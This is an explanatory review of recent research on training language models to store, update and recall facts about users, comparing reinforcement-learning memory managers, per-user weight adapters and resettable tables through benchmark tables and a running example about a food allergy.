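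The effect of preference-based fine-tuning on retrieval depends on whether the assistant controls the search. If the assistant decides when to search and what to search for, training could teach it to look up the user's allergies before suggesting any recipe. If the application uses a separate model that compares vectors to pick passages, changing the assistant's weights doesn't affect which passages that model picks.

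Some memory errors can be reduced without training. In *MINTEVAL*, accuracy fell as questions reached further back into the history, but adding dates to the text and the questions substantially reduced the drop. If the September prompt contained "March: allergic to peanuts" and "June: tests show cashews, not peanuts", the dates would show which entry was current.

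## Can training teach a model to manage or absorb its own memories?

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to keep better notes about a user. In studies from 2025 and 2026, small models improved at storing, updating and looking up facts, some after training on only a few hundred examples. The reward usually came from correct answers or completed tasks, not from a preference for one reply over another. Researchers have also encoded users' histories as numbers inside the model. The most promising of these methods leave the shared weights unchanged and store each user's changes separately.

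### Rewarding a note for a later answer

Yan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-R1*, trained small models for two jobs. A memory manager maintains a store of facts, and an answering model replies to questions from that store. Suppose the store contains "Allergy: peanuts", and in June the user mentions that tests have shown an allergy to cashews instead. The manager's training then works as follows:

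1. A model extracts the new fact from the message, and software fetches related entries from the store.
2. The manager picks one of four operations (add an entry, update one, delete one or do nothing) and writes any new text.
3. Software applies the operation to the store.
4. The answering model, whose weights stay fixed at this stage, uses the new store to answer a question such as "What is the user allergic to?"
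5. The manager gets a reward of 1 if the answer exactly matches the correct one, and 0 otherwise.

Nobody has to label the right operation. In one version of the training, which uses GRPO, the manager tries several operations in the same situation, and each receives a score relative to the others:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

If the manager tries four operations and only the update leads to a correct answer, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The update then scores 1.73 and the others −0.58 each, so the update becomes more probable. If all four fail, the rewards are equal, so the manager learns nothing from them.

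A rater in ordinary preference training would compare two replies to the June message, which was mainly about travel insurance. The replies could be equally good even if one came with a correct note and the other with none. Memory-R1's reward depends on whether the note helps later, not on the June reply. However, this method needs a question with a known answer, which is easy to write for an allergy but harder for a user's taste in films.

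The answering model goes through similar training. It receives 60 entries from the store, picks out the relevant ones and answers, and again gets a reward of 1 or 0. Yan and colleagues trained on 152 questions from LoCoMo, the set of ten long synthetic conversations, and tested on 1,307 others. The table shows scores from a judging model.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0, without training | 45.7 | 53.3 |
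| Imitating GPT-5's operations and answers | 58.8 | 61.1 |
| Memory-R1 with GRPO | 62.7 | 61.5 |

Training clearly helped, but reinforcement learning scored four points higher than imitation on Llama and only 0.4 higher on Qwen. The practical advantage of reinforcement learning is that it doesn't need a stronger model to imitate. Much of the gain came from training the model to answer from its notes rather than to keep them. When Yan and colleagues replaced the trained answering model with an untrained one, the Llama score fell from 62.7 to 47.8.

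In one of their showcase examples, a speaker called Joanna is already on record as allergic to most reptiles and furry animals. She says she would get two turtles if she weren't allergic, and that she has discovered she is also allergic to cockroaches. The untrained manager deleted three entries, including the one about reptiles and fur, and added "allergic to turtles and cockroaches". The trained manager kept the old allergies and added the new one, but its updated entry wrongly lists cockroaches among the reptiles.

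### Practice on the test

Memory-R1 was trained and tested on questions from LoCoMo, whereas Mem0 was not trained on that benchmark. Wang, Takanobu and colleagues (2025) object in *Mem-α* that this makes the task comparatively easy. The developers of DeltaMem, a later system, also point out that Memory-R1 was trained directly on LoCoMo.

The objection is fair but doesn't apply to every comparison. The imitation method used the same training data, so its scores are a reasonable baseline. Yan and colleagues also report improvements on LongMemEval and another set of conversations without further training. The sizes of the question sets (152 for training, 81 for validation and 1,307 for testing) suggest they divided LoCoMo by conversation, in which case the model had not seen the test conversations before.

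Yan and colleagues also left out LoCoMo's unanswerable questions, an omission that may matter more in use. The training therefore never rewarded the model for saying that it had no relevant note, and a reward for matching the correct answer does not penalize guessing.

Wang and colleagues trained on more varied material, including conversations, stories and classification examples. Their model, Qwen3 4B, maintains a summary of at most 512 tokens that always stays in its context window, a list of facts and a list of dated events. Its reward has four parts:

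r = r_answers + r_format + 0.05 · r_short + 0.1 · r_content

The first part measures how well a fixed model answers questions from the finished memory. The second is the share of memory commands that run without error. The third is 1 minus the length of the memory divided by the length of the input, so a 5,000-token memory of a 20,000-token input scores 0.75. A larger Qwen model determines the last part by judging whether each change to the memory is valid.

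After training on 562 examples, the model's average score rose from 0.389 to 0.642 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4.1 mini, using the same memory system without training, scored 0.517. Removing the reward for individual notes (r_content) lowered the trained model's score to 0.543, even though later answers still counted. Raising the weight on brevity from 0.05 to 0.4 shrank the memory by more than half and lowered the score to 0.509.

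The training examples had at most 30,000 tokens, but the model also did well on much longer inputs. On a separate benchmark with inputs of up to 474,000 tokens, it averaged 0.592, compared with 0.502 for plain retrieval. It did worse than plain retrieval on that benchmark's questions about past chats, scoring 0.520 against 0.581. Wang and colleagues also left out conflicting information because they considered the available tests unrealistic, so the model had no dedicated practice in replacing an old fact with a new one that contradicts it.

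### Comparing the notes with a target

A reward based on later questions ignores any note that no question asks about. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaMem*, reward the notes directly. They had a language model invent users, events and conversations, along with the changes that each conversation should cause in the store. Software then compares the trained model's changes with the target changes. It matches entries with similar meanings and checks what share of the target's keywords each matched entry contains. If S is the sum of these shares,

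precision = S / (number of changes made)

recall = S / (number of changes in the target)

and the main reward is their F1 score. Suppose the June conversation should produce two entries, one about cashews and one about an upcoming trip. The model writes three. The cashew entry has all the keywords, the trip entry has half of them, and the third is useless. S is 1.5, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.75 and the reward is 0.6. A single question about allergies would have given full marks and missed both faults.

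The table shows results for two Qwen3 models before and after this training. HaluMem tests separate steps of memory, and PersonaMem tests whether answers fit the information the system has about a user.

| Test | 4B, before | 4B, after | 8B, before | 8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, answers | 70.1 | 74.0 | 71.0 | 75.1 |
| HaluMem, extracting facts | 65.1 | 79.6 | 68.0 | 80.7 |
| HaluMem, updating facts | 25.4 | 38.9 | 31.8 | 41.5 |
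| HaluMem, answers | 60.1 | 65.6 | 62.5 | 66.4 |
| PersonaMem | 55.5 | 60.1 | 57.1 | 63.6 |

Extraction and updating improved by 10 to 15 points, but answers improved by only 4 to 7. Updating remained the weakest step. The gains are more convincing than Memory-R1's because Zhang and colleagues trained on invented conversations instead of the benchmarks.

The reward may miss a note that reverses a fact. "Allergic to peanuts, not cashews" contains the same keywords as "allergic to cashews, not peanuts", and the two are similar enough that the software might match them. The method also trains a model to take notes as another language model would, which isn't necessarily what users want. The model can only add and update entries, so it can't learn when to delete one.

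### Looking back at earlier notes

Even a well-trained model will sometimes discard a detail that later matters. MemAgent can't recover such a detail because it reads a long text in pieces and keeps rewriting a single memory. *Look Back to Reason Forward* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with ReMemR1, which saves every earlier version of the memory. After each piece of text, the model rewrites its memory and writes a search query, and software returns the old version that best matches the query's words.

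The training rewards a correct final answer. It also gives smaller rewards when a rewrite brings words from the correct answer into the model's memory, or when a search recovers such words. These intermediate rewards ease the problem of credit assignment (telling which steps helped), which also affects long conversations.

Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. They gave the models 200 documents per question in training and up to 6,400, or roughly a million tokens, in testing. The table shows accuracy at 6,400 documents. 2WikiMultiHopQA is a similar test that they did not use in training.

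| Model and test | MemAgent | ReMemR1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, HotpotQA | 58.8 | 66.1 |
| 3B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 25.9 | 37.8 |
| 7B, HotpotQA | 75.8 | 80.8 |
| 7B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 44.7 | 50.3 |

Search helped only when the system learned what to search for. When the 3B system always searched with the original question, its accuracy on HotpotQA with 400 documents was 60.9, below MemAgent's 68.8. With learned queries, it reached 74.0.

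Both systems are given the question before they start reading, so this is long-context work, like QwenLong-L1.5's, and not memory between sessions. An assistant taking notes in June hasn't yet received the user's September request for a noodle recipe. Saving old versions of the notes could still help, because the assistant could recover a fact that a later summary left out.

### Ordinary files as memory

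In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (September 2026) taught agents to keep notes using the ordinary commands programmers use to create, search and edit files, with no special memory commands. When an agent's context window fills up or it finishes part of a task, the software prompts it to save a short file and then clears the conversation. The files remain, but the agent has to open them itself.

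The reward depends only on success at the task. In the shopping tasks, an agent makes six purchases, and the software clears the conversation after each correct one. A later purchase may depend on a colour or flavour the customer chose earlier. The other tasks involve repairing software, researching questions and building machine-learning models. The table gives success rates for Qwen3.5 4B.

| Method | Shopping | Repairs | Research | Model building | Average |
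|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files, no training | 11.6 | 10.9 | 36.7 | 10.2 | 17.4 |
| Mem0, no training | 15.6 | 14.8 | 37.5 | 10.9 | 19.7 |
| Trained with special memory tools (AgeMem) | 16.7 | 26.6 | 28.1 | 29.7 | 25.3 |
| Trained with compaction | 97.5 | 19.5 | 50.8 | 24.2 | 48.0 |
| Trained with files | 97.1 | 26.6 | 55.5 | 38.3 | 54.4 |

Training with files tripled the average success rate, adding 37 points. Part of this gain is skill at the tasks rather than memory. When the researchers erased the trained agent's notes the first time its context was cleared, average success fell by only 14.1 points. The agent could write new notes afterwards, so this test doesn't measure the full value of memory. The gain also depended on learning to handle the files. When the researchers excluded file-related responses from the training updates, average success reached only 21.1%.

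The special tools failed because the model almost never tried them. During training, AgeMem attempted its memory tools in 53 of 261,941 responses and never completed the sequence of storing a fact, retrieving it and using it. Luo and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, which included a great deal of code and so made the model likely to produce ordinary file commands. Before reinforcement learning, the model gave the tokens of these commands a typical probability of between 30% and 93%, depending on the operation, and gave those of the special tools a lower probability in every case.

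Reinforcement learning by itself can build on little beyond the actions a model already produces, because it can't reward an action the model never tries. Memory-R1 and Mem-α still succeeded with special memory commands. Memory-R1's manager had to choose one of four operations for every new fact, so it couldn't avoid trying them, whereas AgeMem's tools were optional. Prompts that force a choice, or supervised examples of good tool use, can therefore supply actions that an agent would rarely discover on its own.

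The agents' memory lasted for one task and served one user. Luo and colleagues trained no models with more than 9 billion weights, and stronger models may already use unfamiliar tools more readily. The shopping tasks resemble a user's separate visits, but Luo and colleagues have not yet shown that the agents can maintain the same files for months.

### Why not update the weights after every conversation?

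Notes take up space in the context window, and the software has to find the right ones. An alternative is to train the model on each conversation so that it absorbs the facts, but this risks catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material erases what the model learned earlier.

A very simple model shows why. Suppose its response to an input is w · x, where w is a list of weights and x is a list of numbers that represents the input. To correct its response to a new input b, training adds a multiple of b to the weights:

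w ← w + c · b

The response to an old input a then changes by c · (a · b). If a and b have nothing in common, a · b is zero and the old response doesn't change. Otherwise, correcting the response to b also changes the response to a. Language models use many of the same weights for almost everything, so most updates also change other responses.

*Delta N-gram* (Wu, 2026) demonstrates the problem on a small scale. A 0.6-billion-parameter model stored 16 facts through ordinary training updates to one of its internal tables. After a second round of writing, it could recall only two to four of them.

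Interference also occurs between users. If a shared model is trained on the conversations of a user with a cashew allergy, it may avoid cashews for everyone. Adding a name or account number to the training text could help the model tell users apart, but then anyone who included that user's details in a prompt might get the model to reveal the allergy. Deleting a fact is also hard, because it has no separate entry in the weights to remove, and restoring an earlier copy of the model would discard what it had since learned from other users.

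Giving each user a separate set of changes avoids most of these problems. The usual method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

W′ = W + B · A

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, and B and A share an inner dimension of eight, then B and A together contain 65,536 values, 0.4% as many as W. An application can load one user's B and A, answer the request, and then remove them.

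### RPMem: a memory made of weights

Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RPMem*, produce such an addition without training the model again for each user. An encoder compresses each session into a block of numbers of fixed size. A learned gate then combines it with the memory of earlier sessions:

h_new = z · h_old + (1 − z) · q

Here q is the new session, h is the accumulated memory, and z is the share of the old memory to keep. The gate sets z separately for each number in the block. Another network turns the result into a LoRA addition for the main model. During development, the researchers trained the encoder and this network so that the main model with the addition would give each next token the same probability as it would when reading the session's text.

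If z were always 0.95, a session's contribution would shrink to 5% after 60 more sessions. With the learned gate, sessions that introduced a new topic retained 6.6 times as much of their original contribution after 60 updates as sessions that added to an existing topic. The June correction could be at a disadvantage because it adds to a topic from March. However, new sessions also weakened old material on the same topic more than material on other topics.

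The table shows accuracy for Qwen3 8B on two tests of whether a model remembers a user's preferences. The PERMA column covers histories with several topics and distracting material, and the PrefEval column covers questions asked after 70 unrelated turns. LightMem stores its memories as text.

| Method | PERMA | PrefEval |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 54.6 | 39.8 |
| Full history in the context window | 70.0 | 45.0 |
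| LightMem | 40.2 | 79.1 |
| Correct facts supplied as text | 65.5 | 80.7 |
| RPMem | 80.6 | 72.4 |

RPMem scored higher than giving the model the full history on both tests, by a wide margin on PrefEval. But its PERMA score is suspiciously high, because it also beat the same model given the correct facts. The likely reason is that Zhao and colleagues trained the gate on answers from each benchmark's own training set, which may have taught it something about the questions. This can't be the whole explanation, since ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples scored only 42.6. A gate trained on PERMA scored 38.1 on a third benchmark, compared with 45.7 for a gate trained on that benchmark, so it's uncertain how well the method would work for users whose conversations look different.

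RPMem is fast once the networks are ready. After 64 sessions, adding another took 0.043 seconds, and the memory stayed at 36.6 mebibytes. Answering a question about a 32,000-token history took 0.055 seconds of model time, compared with 4.3 seconds when the model read the history. But RPMem uses far more storage than text, which took 0.14 mebibytes for the 64 sessions. Memories for a million users would need about 38 terabytes. The model also lost some general ability with a user's memory loaded. Its score for following checkable instructions fell from 81.7 to 77.9, and its maths and knowledge scores fell by one to two points.

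Keeping each user's memory separate lets the application delete everything about that user, but the user still can't open the memory and change "peanuts" to "cashews". To remove a single session, the application would have to rebuild the memory from the remaining sessions, which means keeping their transcripts or compressed versions. A developer who wants to let users check and correct individual facts would still need a text record.

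### Delta N-gram: a table that can be cleared

Wu's method writes to a table that some models already contain. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the last two or three tokens determine which rows of the table the model reads. Delta N-gram leaves the original table T₀ alone and stores changes in a separate patch:

T = T₀ + Δ

Clearing Δ restores the original model exactly. Each user could have a separate Δ, which would keep one user's facts out of another's replies. A small network reads new text and moves the relevant rows toward new values, without the heavy computation of ordinary training. Facts in different rows don't interfere, just as inputs in the simple model don't interfere when a · b is zero.

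In the 0.6-billion-weight prototype, this method kept all 16 facts after the second round of writing. But when Wu rephrased the questions, the model did no better than with an empty patch. That is a serious weakness for an assistant, because a user who once wrote "I'm allergic to cashews" may later ask for a quick dinner without mentioning the allergy.

The full-sized model made 35,000 writes over seven tasks without becoming unstable, and its accuracy on tasks it had already learned fell by at most 0.5 percentage points, compared with 7.3 for ordinary training updates. However, it recalled only 23% to 25% of the examples it had written, and its test scores on the new tasks fell slightly. Because it stored so little, its low forgetting is a modest achievement. The writes also disturbed the model's processing of general text more than ordinary updates to the table had, mainly because every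 example changed a few rows for common formatting. The method is a promising way to undo changes, but it is not yet a useful memory for facts about people.

### Could preferences train a memory?

None of these seven systems learned from human comparisons, although other researchers or companies may have tried it. Two experiments come close by using a language model as the judge. In Mem-α, judging each note improved the results. Yan and colleagues replaced exact matching with a judge's score when they trained Memory-R1's answering model with PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm. The judge's rating of the Llama model rose from 57.5 to 63.6, but word overlap with the correct answers fell from 41.1 to 33.7 because the model became wordy, a habit that preference pairs often encourage too. Asked whether two people had studied together, it gave a long sentence with an explanation, while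 the version trained with exact matching answered "Yes".

To compare two edits to the store, a human rater needs to see the old entries, the June message and both proposed versions. The rater can then tell which edit corrects an allergy, but not which new details are worth storing, because a note made in June may not be useful until September. If the assistant edited its notes once a day, it would make about 90 other edits by then, and one rating of the September reply wouldn't show which of them mattered. Developers could avoid the wait by using old conversations whose later sessions they already have. They would make two different edits at the June point, keep everything else the same and generate a September reply from each store. A rater would then choose the better recipe, and training would reinforce the edit that led to it. Memory-R1 uses the same procedure, but with exact match instead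 of a rater.

The method would work best if the June edit had little effect on the sessions in between. A wrong note might have prompted the user to correct the assistant in July, but that correction wouldn't appear in the saved conversations. Raters would also have to read private histories, or at least a list of true facts drawn from them. Invented users, like those in DeltaMem, would avoid the privacy problem, but their needs might not resemble those of real people.

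Human preferences add little when the remembered fact is an allergy, because a program or a judging model can check whether a recipe contains cashews. Preferences would be more useful where no single answer is correct, such as whether to mention a past illness when a user asks for exercise advice. Raters could teach an assistant when a remembered fact is helpful or intrusive. But they could also teach it to use personal details simply because people like being remembered.
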